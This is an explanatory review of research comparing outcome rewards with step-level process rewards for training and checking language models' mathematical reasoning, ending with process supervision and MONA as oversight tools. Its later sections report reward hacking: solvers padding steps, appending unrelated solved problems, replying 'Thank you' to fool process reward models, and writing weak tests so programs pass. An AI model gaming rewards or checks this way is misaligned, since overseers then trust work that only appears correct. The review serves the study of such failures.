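A wide range of possible answers gives less protection against lucky answers than it seems to. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found many lucky answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on outcomes. They use the term Miracle Steps for cases where the correct result suddenly appears with no derivation. They then had the model answer without writing any reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer 83% of the time on problems where the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% on problems with other kinds of lucky answer. On AIME, 64 random guesses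 would cover only 6% of the range.

Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorized many answers in pretraining, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, varied problems don't help either, because the model can recall the answers it has memorized without reasoning correctly. The developer would need problems the model hasn't seen.

Many lucky answers are less serious than this. Of the 131 flaws that Mang and colleagues classified, 21 were Miracle Steps, 34 were skipped conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero, and 15 were errors that didn't affect the answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 18.2% of the steps in responses with right answers are wrong, but a wrong step that the model later corrects doesn't necessarily make the answer lucky.

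### Does outcome training make reasoning more valid?

Wen and colleagues tested their theory with CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that also requires a judge to approve an attempt's written reasoning, or chain of thought. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome training on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

The base model caught up with the trained one on pass@k as the number of attempts grew, which Yue and colleagues had also found. But the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, which are easier, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

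Guessing plausibly helped the base model on AIME. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) warns that random guessing can solve any problem with a numerical answer, given enough attempts. 1,024 random guesses from 0 to 999 would include the right answer 64% of the time.

The comparison depends on the judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that assessed each solution three times. Wen and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand, mainly on problems where the model being judged sometimes got the right answer but the judge approved none of its reasoning. Those checks can show that the judge was right to reject a solution, but they can't show how often it accepted flawed ones. Voting three times also helps little if the judge misses the same error each time.

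In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) planted errors in 720 solutions with right answers to test whether judge models would notice. The judge approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the copies with one number changed in the middle. Two larger judges approved 93% and 98% of the altered copies, as often as they approved the originals. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning barely changed any judge's approval rate. The 8-billion-parameter judge accepted most solutions with a wrong final answer.

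These tests are somewhat harsh. A solution can still work despite one altered number if the later lines use the correct one, and reasoning models often use the last quarter of a solution to recheck an answer they have already found. The audit shows that the judges miss small errors. They might still recognize an outright guess, but *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) found that three leading models gave reasoning high marks for completeness even when substantial parts were missing.

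The audit also found that pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@K by an average of 19.7 points for models of the Qwen2.5 generation, but by only 4.1 points for newer ones. The gap may be smaller because newer models guess less, or because the judge approves almost any solution with a right answer. The planted errors suggest that the judge's leniency explains much of the change. The judge rejected many of the older models' solutions, so Wen and colleagues' result may still hold for the model they studied. But if flaws are harder to spot in the trained model's solutions, the judge's verdicts would overstate the trained model's lead.

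People who have checked solutions by hand report fairly good results. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that most right answers in a manually checked random sample were supported by valid reasoning.

Wen and colleagues also have evidence that depends less on the judge. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the trained model's solutions, and the copy matched the trained model's first-attempt accuracy. As reinforcement learning progressed, even solutions whose reasoning the judge had faulted became more useful as training data. This suggests outcome training improved the reasoning in some way, but the test measures only right answers, so it can't show that the reasoning became valid.

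Their own training run shows where answer checks stop helping. The share of right answers with approved reasoning rose from the early steps onwards. After 400 steps, the model got nearly every attempt right on most training questions, but for the median question in this group, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the right answers. When every attempt at a question succeeds, the attempts give no training signal, so training does not push the model to replace the remaining flawed reasoning, as in the single-problem example above.

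*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines a different fault, where the written reasoning doesn't establish the answer or has little influence on it. Outcome training did not generally improve the reasoning in either respect, except on tasks where it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On algorithmic tasks, such as manipulating a matrix, the model could learn a shortcut and write only a rough plan of the steps.

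### Rewarding only answers with approved reasoning

A developer could withhold the reward when a right answer comes from faulty reasoning. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *PRIME*, which introduces a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name. For each of the benchmark's 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, experts judged whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was sound. The paper reports that about 17% of the solutions reached a right answer by faulty reasoning. The share is probably lower among ordinary solutions, because the figure seems to describe the benchmark itself, which keeps only solutions on which a judge gave inconsistent verdicts over eight trials.

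They then trained two Qwen3 base models with different judges. Some judges only compared the final answer with a reference, while others also had to approve the derivation before the model got a reward. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Judge during training | Derivation must pass? | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 17.13% | 24.79% |
| Answer-matching program | No | 35.04% | 39.07% |
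| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 37.12% | 43.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 34.40% | 42.20% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 37.16% | 42.14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 41.26% | 44.82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 41.70% | 47.07% |

With the 120-billion-parameter judge, checking the derivation added 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. The same judge read the answers in both cases, so better answer matching can't explain these gains.

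The judge's ability still seems to matter a lot. Models trained with 4- or 8-billion-parameter judges that checked derivations did no better than models trained with GPT-OSS-120B judging answers alone. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, the smaller of the trained models kept about nine-tenths of the gain and the larger kept less than half. A judge that can solve the problems also teaches the model which methods are sound through its verdicts. Wang and colleagues didn't test a small judge on answers alone, so their results don't show how much checking derivations helps when the judge is no stronger than the model it trains.

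GPT-OSS-120B, the filter that produced the gain, recognized only 46% of the lucky answers in the benchmark. The gain was also uneven, and the 14B model's accuracy on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. The runs were short, with about 307,000 attempts if each of the 300 steps used 64 problems and 16 attempts at each. R1-Zero's training had 17 times as many, although the rewards in the shorter runs had already levelled off. These benchmarks compare models by their final answers, so they don't measure how much more valid the reasoning became.

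Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to score each solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for the problem, and used its scores in place of outcome rewards. They counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved only if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and approved reasoning. By this measure, the model trained with outcome rewards solved 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with the new rewards solved 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, although harmless errors became more common as the solutions grew more detailed.

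Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the criteria, supplied the scores for training the reward model, and judged the final solutions. It agreed well with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90), and a manual check found no bias towards the new method. But Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of learning from a stronger model.

Both experiments support judging the reasoning, but neither used a PRM for training. The judges gave one verdict or score to the whole attempt, so every token shared the same final reward. Mang and colleagues also compared ways of detecting lucky answers. A 7-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 score of 0.381, against 0.693 for their reward model. The comparison favours their method because its scorer had problem-specific criteria that the PRM lacked.

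### Proofs in ordinary language

Checking the final answer does not help when the task is to prove a statement, because the statement is given and the model only has to produce the reasoning. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero without learned scorers but adopted one for proofs in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then declare them correct.

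They first trained a verifier. Mathematicians gave each proof in the training data a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then scores the proof, and its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

This reward has the same loophole as the one in TIPS. The verifier can give a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that don't exist. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

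The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. If the format is right, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward

where the verifier gives the proof score. The self-assessment reward depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on the meta-verifier's rating. If that rating is perfect, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Model gives itself 1 | Model gives itself 0.5 | Model gives itself 0 |
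|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Under DeepSeek's reward, a model receives 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof and nothing for hiding it. A correct proof receives much more, so giving up isn't attractive. A model that expects its proof to score either 1 or 0 maximizes its expected reward by admitting a flaw whenever it judges one to be more likely than not. The reward in *FABSVer* lacks this property.

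As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported errors, and retrained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds this procedure needed no human labels.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They did require a lot of sampling, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of refinement.

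The verifier is an ORM, because it scores whole proofs and its training used no step labels. Unlike an ORM trained on answer checks, it learned from experts' judgments of the reasoning. A learned judge of this kind seems hard to avoid for proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues didn't compare the verifier with a PRM, but their results show that a model can become very good at proofs without one.

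### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle makes even that judge unnecessary. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. An outcome reward of 1 therefore guarantees that the whole proof is valid. In the pens problem, a formal proof that used 60 − 18 = 48 would fail, even if a later error brought the result back to 7.

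Shao and colleagues cite two systems that write formal proofs. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO with intensive computation, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, the same number as DeepSeekMath-V2.

Formal checking doesn't make successes more frequent, so a model that never finds a valid proof still earns no reward. But Lean reports where a proof fails, and a developer could use those error locations as step-level feedback without training a PRM.

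The guarantee covers only the formal statement and its proof. If someone translates the pens problem with six boxes instead of five, Lean will accept a valid proof that each pupil gets 9 pens. If the model first reasons in ordinary language, an outcome reward for the proof also reinforces any invalid reasoning that came before it.

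## How learned step scorers fare as rewards and as selectors

Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but no comparable checker exists for reasoning in ordinary language, so step-level feedback there usually comes from a PRM. Some of a PRM's mistakes come from its training labels, and others appear when a solver learns to write steps that score well without being good.

### Where the labels come from

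Zhang and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter PRM on each of three sets of step labels. They produced two of the sets by labelling 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling eight continuations from each step and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge the steps. The third set was PRM800K, which has human labels.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | First errors found, hardest set | Correct solutions passed, hardest set |
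|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at locating errors, with less than a third of the data. It learned from different solutions than the other two PRMs, so the labels may not be the only cause. Those two learned from the same solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels.

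With sampled continuations, a wrong step gets a good label if any of the eight repairs the mistake, so using a stronger model makes these labels worse at catching errors. If the model repairs a wrong step half the time instead of one time in ten, the step gets a good label 99.6% of the time instead of 57%. On hard problems, correct steps can get bad labels. If a correct step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time. This probably explains why the PRM trained on continuations rejected nearly half of the correct solutions in the hardest set. When Zhang and colleagues required more of the continuations to succeed, results on both tests got worse as they raised the threshold. *SCAN* (2025) also identifies noise and the computation they require as the two main problems with such labels.

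Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining the two automatic methods. They kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge model placed the error at the same point, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

They also tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Averaged over the four problem sets, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, and one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. The team's final PRMs, trained on the combined labels, found it in 53.9% with 7 billion parameters and 58.1% with 72 billion. Some of the other PRMs seem to have become ORMs in practice. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of the solutions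 they selected.

### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Noisy labels matter more once a PRM supplies the training reward, because the solver can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the usual way of combining step scores makes this much easier. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, which encourages padding, just as adding up step values does.

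Suppose the failed pens attempt opens with a line that restates the question, and a PRM gives the lines these invented scores:

| Line | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | +0.9 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| 5 × 12 = 60 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 60 − 18 = 48 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Each pupil gets 8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

Summing gives the restatement the most credit, although the attempt fails. The model could earn 1.8 instead of 1.3 by stopping after the second line.

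PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, values an attempt by its worst step, so padding the attempt with extra steps can't raise its value. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, multiplying each step's score by a weight proportional to exp(−score ÷ 0.1). In the example, the false subtraction gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

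PURE can't reward the good part of a failed attempt. Because it uses the minimum, the correct step 5 × 12 = 60 gets the same −0.8 as the false subtraction.

### PURE's results

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, then trained three Qwen base models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. For each model, one run took its rewards only from answer checks, another only from the PRM, and a third from the PRM on every problem plus answer checks on a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

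| Starting model | Before training | Checked answers only | PRM only | PRM and some checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper reports a PRM-only average of 49.3%, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%, the same as with checked answers. The PRM alone was therefore about as good a reward as the answer checker, and combining the two was better than using either alone for all three models. Runs that used the PRM also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps.

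The combination's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, where the combined run solved nine more. The leads on the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are spread more evenly across benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favors any method that peaks and then collapses. They didn't combine the PRM with answer checks on all 8,000 problems, which a developer with all the answers would want to try.

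### How solvers exploited the PRM

When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the benchmark average had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The solver had learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem.

By the end of another run, the model was writing solutions as one enormous step, because the baseline subtracted the average step score once per step and so penalized attempts with more steps. A baseline that didn't depend on the number of steps fixed this.

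The last exploit persisted after the change from sums to minimums. In every run that relied on the PRM alone, the solver eventually produced replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this began around step 270, when the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow, and "Thank you" contains no mistake. An answer checker gives such a reply zero, and checking answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the collapse.

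Answer checks didn't prevent every failure. In a run with doubled PRM rewards, the solver began writing long, repetitive attempts that still contained the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM might have scored the repetition low, but its training data contained nothing like it.

### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

PURE's combined run still relied mainly on the PRM. In VeriGate, a method from May 2026, Agrawal and colleagues give priority to the answer check instead. VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, and a PRM's step scores when all the attempts fail. In that case, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones. VeriGate then subtracts the mean of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

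The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Reward | When the PRM counts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers, GRPO | Never | 24.8% |
| Checked answers, GRPO with its length bias removed | Never | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per attempt | Always | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per attempt | When every attempt fails | 26.7% |
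| PRM step credit | Always | 21.7% |
| PRM step credit (VeriGate) | When every attempt fails | 27.8% |

Letting the answer checker decide when the PRM score counts made by far the largest difference. With that rule in place, crediting each step separately added only 1.1 points over using one PRM score for the whole attempt. VeriGate leads the better of the two outcome-only controls by 1.2 points, but it would be slightly behind without the AMC benchmark.

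With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%. The improvements of about 20% and 12% reported in the abstract for the two sizes are averages of relative gains. For the larger model, a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME, which is one more problem out of 30, counts as a 50% gain. Agrawal and colleagues also compared VeriGate with TreeRPO, which branches each attempt into a tree and uses the outcomes to assign credit to steps. On three benchmarks, VeriGate averaged 39.8% and TreeRPO 37.2%, with most of the difference again on AIME.

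VeriGate adds up step scores, a practice that Cheng and colleagues blame for the collapse of their own runs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an exploit gains nothing if it shifts or rescales all the summed credits in a group equally, but padding raises only the padded attempt's credits. If every line scores 0.5, the first line of a ten-line attempt gets a credit of 5 and the first line of a four-line attempt gets 2, so the longer attempt still looks better. VeriGate's main protection is that it switches the PRM off when any attempt in a group reaches the right answer. The PRM still has plenty of influence, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO through the data.

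PRMs are also likely to be least reliable on those problems. The PRM in these experiments separated right solutions from wrong ones fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where it gave low scores to many right solutions. When every attempt in a group fails, the PRM only has to rank wrong attempts, which may be easier or harder than separating right from wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this by training only on 2,969 problems that the small model still failed after a pass of GRPO. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 24.7% on the general benchmarks, against 14.9% for one trained with GRPO. PRM rewards therefore kept training useful when answers provided almost no signal, but the VeriGate model still succeeded only about 1.6% of the time on the hard problems.

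The solver trained on one PRM score per attempt learned to exploit that PRM. Its answers scored 0.51 under the PRM used in training but 0.03 under a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate solver's answers scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both solvers were right about equally often. The wrong answers that the training PRM scored highly tended to be long, with many steps and certain recurring stylistic words.

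### A PRM that beats checked answers

*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a PRM trained without any answer key can be a better reward than checked answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each training solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. A 14-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. One trained on labels from a judge that had seen the right answer scored 66.4, but those labels apparently didn't come from repeated votes.

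Rahman and colleagues used two kinds of PRM in training. One only labelled the steps and gave a verdict on the solution, while the other explained each label before giving it. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Most likely answer | Average of 16 sampled answers |
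|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Checked answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM that only labels | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM that explains its labels | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The averages over 16 answers are less noisy. By that measure, the PRM that only labels was a slightly worse reward than checked answers, and the PRM that explains its labels was clearly better. Yet the PRM that explains its labels scored lower on ProcessBench (65.7 against 67.5), so the PRM with the higher score on a test of judging steps isn't always the better reward.

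The 47.4% result isn't evidence that step-level credit helps, because the reward in that run was the PRM's single verdict on the whole solution, shared by every token. The run more closely resembles the experiments in which a judge had to approve the derivation before a right answer earned a reward. The PRM also had twice as many parameters as the solver and had learned from a still larger model, so its verdicts carried information the solver lacked. A random reward produced no improvement, so not just any reward would have worked.

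Another run did test step-level credit, by changing the verdict-based advantages so that training no longer penalized correct steps in attempts with negative advantages or rewarded incorrect steps in attempts with positive ones. In the failed pens attempt, the correct step 5 × 12 = 60 would get zero advantage, and the false subtraction would keep its penalty. Accuracy averaged 44.0% over MATH-500 and two years of AIME, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for checked answers. This is some of the better evidence that locating errors helps beyond a good verdict, though two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

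The solvers found ways to exploit these PRMs too:

- **Appending a solved problem.** After failing the question, the solver added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM approved the result. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy fell to almost zero. Strict format rules, such as allowing only one answer, stopped this.
- **Splitting steps.** One reward was 0.4 times the share of correct steps plus 0.6 times the verdict. A failed attempt with three correct lines out of four earns 0.30, and splitting its calculations until 19 lines out of 20 are correct raises this to 0.38. In one example, a 19-step solution grew to 39 steps later in training.
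- **Merging steps.** When the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, the solver put its whole solution into one step.

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with the majority answer, without a PRM. At first this worked as well as rewarding checked answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the solver gave the same wrong answer every time. Their results suggest that a strong judge can replace an answer key. They don't show how much a judge would add to an answer key, because the study didn't combine the PRM with checked answers.

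### Selecting with and without a checker

When the user has a checker, such as good tests for a program, it can pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one. A PRM can then only shorten the search. Suppose a model writes ten lines per attempt and succeeds one time in four. It fails three times on average before it succeeds, so finding a correct answer takes an average of 40 lines. If the first error is equally likely to be in any line, a perfect PRM that stopped each failed attempt at its first error would cut the average to 3 × 5.5 + 10 = 26.5 lines. The PRM's own computation reduces this saving, and a PRM that stops good attempts can make the search longer.

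Without a checker, the main alternatives to a PRM are majority voting and ORMs. None of the three 7-billion-parameter PRMs in the comparison of labels beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues' final PRMs did better, scoring 67.6% with 7 billion parameters and 69.3% with 72 billion. An ORM with 72 billion parameters scored 68.9%. The best PRM recovered just over a third of the 8.5-point gap between majority voting and a perfect selector, and the ORM recovered nearly as much.

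PRMs can gain more from a larger pool of attempts. When an older 7-billion-parameter model generated 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, Cheng and colleagues' PRM chose a right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for voting. But a larger pool doesn't guarantee an advantage. In Feng and colleagues' tests on contest problems, the 72-billion-parameter PRM and voting tied at 64 attempts.

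The best way to combine step scores depends on how the training steps were labeled. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, makes sense when each one estimates the probability that a step is valid. But a PRM trained on sampled continuations estimates the probability of reaching the correct answer from that step. If these estimates rise from 0.4 to 0.7 to 1 over a solution, their product is 0.28, although success is certain by the end. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score works better for such PRMs.

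### Four kinds of scorer in 14 domains

Most of these comparisons use mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* extends them to 14 domains, including law, health and history, using ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It compares ORMs and PRMs, each in a discriminative form that gives a number directly and a generative form that writes an analysis before its verdict. All four start from the same model, which many earlier comparisons didn't ensure.

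In mathematics, with human step labels, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues would expect. Both generative scorers did better, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Across the 14 domains, the generative ORM did best, the two discriminative scorers were about equal, and the generative PRM did worst. The generative ORM also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, it did best on one solver's answers and about as well as the generative PRM on the other's.

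Outside mathematics, the PRMs had worse labels than the ORMs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled the steps for the PRMs, while the ORMs learned from exact answer checks. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse. The comparison therefore shows how PRMs fare against ORMs when nobody pays experts to label steps, as is usual in law or medicine.

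The paper's main explanation is that PRMs handle long, self-correcting solutions badly. Their training data includes each solution only up to its first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after an error is also wrong, so they tend to reject solutions that later correct an error. On ProcessBench solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, both PRMs did poorly, and the larger versions did worse than the smaller ones. The ORMs improved with size. Their performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, so they weren't simply recognizing memorized answers.

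But those solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench's 3,400 cases, so they are almost certainly the 521 on which Zhang and colleagues wanted PRMs to report an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore count rejecting them as a success, while the other paper counts it as a failure. Some of the solutions may contain mistakes that are later corrected, and others may reach the right answer by luck, but neither paper separates the two. A user who wants only the right answer should prefer the ORM's verdict here, but one who needs to rely on the reasoning should want the lucky answers rejected.

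Long solutions also give a PRM more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently, it passes a correct five-step solution 90% of the time and a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time. The paper proves a related result, that the PRM's squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the ORM's stays below a fixed limit. The proof assumes a limit on the variance of the ORM's error, so it doesn't show that long solutions are as easy for an ORM to judge as short ones.

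The data fit this account only partly. PRMs fell further behind ORMs as solutions got longer. Across question categories, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting also fell as average solution length rose, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was only −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and +0.32 and +0.40 for the ORMs. If each of the 14 domains contributes one point, only the −0.61 correlation is clearly stronger than chance would produce.

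Filtering also limited the generative PRM's training data. The researchers trained it on analyses written by another model and kept an analysis only if its step labels matched the existing ones up to the first error. If the two sets of labels agree on each step 95% of the time, the analysis of a correct five-step solution passes this filter 77% of the time, and that of a 20-step solution 36%. The filter left the PRM with 94,156 training examples, mostly from shorter solutions, while the generative ORM had 171,780. Relaxing the filter kept more examples but didn't improve performance, so the smaller training set can't fully explain the PRM's weaker results.

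Generative ORMs are also slow. With ten analyses per solution, the one in this study took 0.057 seconds to score a solution, more than 100 times as long as either discriminative scorer. The paper recommends a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, step labels are clean and speed matters, and a generative ORM for long solutions or mixed subjects. The paper didn't use reinforcement learning to train any scorer on that scorer's verdicts. TIPS did so without step labels and greatly improved a generative PRM, so the generative PRM's last place here may not carry over to judges trained that way.

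## Step-level feedback as a means of oversight

Developers need to know whether a model does what they intended, including on tasks where bad behaviour can earn a good score. Step-level feedback might help with that even if it didn't improve accuracy.

### Trusting a process instead of its results

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organization Ought, make this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They point out that people often trust a system without having seen it succeed at anything similar. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

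They prefer supervising the process partly because some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a vaccine decades ahead, have no usable outcomes. That reason doesn't apply when a program can check the answer, but their other reason still does. An outcome measure usually only approximates what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to raise the measure in some other way, which they think could eventually include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

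Their remedy is to split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. In a literature review, one component could write search queries, another could judge whether each study was a randomized trial, and a third could summarize the remaining studies. Each is trained on human demonstrations or feedback for its own task. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that a system trained as a whole on its final results would almost always score better on any single metric.

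Lightman and colleagues cite this argument for rewarding reasoning that people endorse. They hoped their better results in selecting solutions would encourage developers to adopt step labels, because competitive pressure can lead developers to reject safer methods that lower performance.

All this assumes that the written steps produce the answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun's design partly enforces this, since the summarizing component works from the studies that the other components pass on. A single language model has no such divisions, so it could recall the 7 in the pens problem and write four acceptable lines around it. A step scorer would reward those lines even though they didn't produce the answer. Mang and colleagues' "Miracle Steps" suggest that something similar happens in practice.

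### Approving actions before their results are known

The assumption matters less when an overseer judges actions, because an action has the same effects whatever reasoning came before it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method on this basis. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, rates each action by how useful it seems likely to be later, without seeing what it leads to. Training then credits the action as follows:

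- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this action + all later rewards
- MONA: reward for this action + the overseer's approval of it

The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways whose purpose the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues trace a similar aim to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents", and *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats MONA as a newer name for process-based supervision.

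In one of their test environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming task, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program to pass them. Another language model rates the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's reward is the share of tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

Suppose the task is to report whether a number is prime. Tests that ask only about 2, 3, 5, 7 and other primes are all correct, but a program that always answers "yes" will pass them. If the model's honest program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests, the rewards are:

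| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Primes only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total reward, so it favours the easy tests. MONA credits that step with a reward of 1 in both cases, so training does not favour them.

Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but simple tests, and then programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on the separate tests. It also tried the simple tests during training, but didn't learn to rely on them.

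Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so step-level feedback alone didn't prevent the exploit. The exploit was prevented because the reward for the program no longer counted in favour of the tests. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

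### What MONA costs

MONA almost by definition earns less measured reward, since it doesn't maximize the total. In the programming environment this loss didn't matter, because the extra reward came from weak tests. It would matter if the outcome measure were accurate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that first looked like a blunder and turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it. Reliably checked mathematics resembles Go in this respect, so a developer using MONA there would lose performance and gain little protection.

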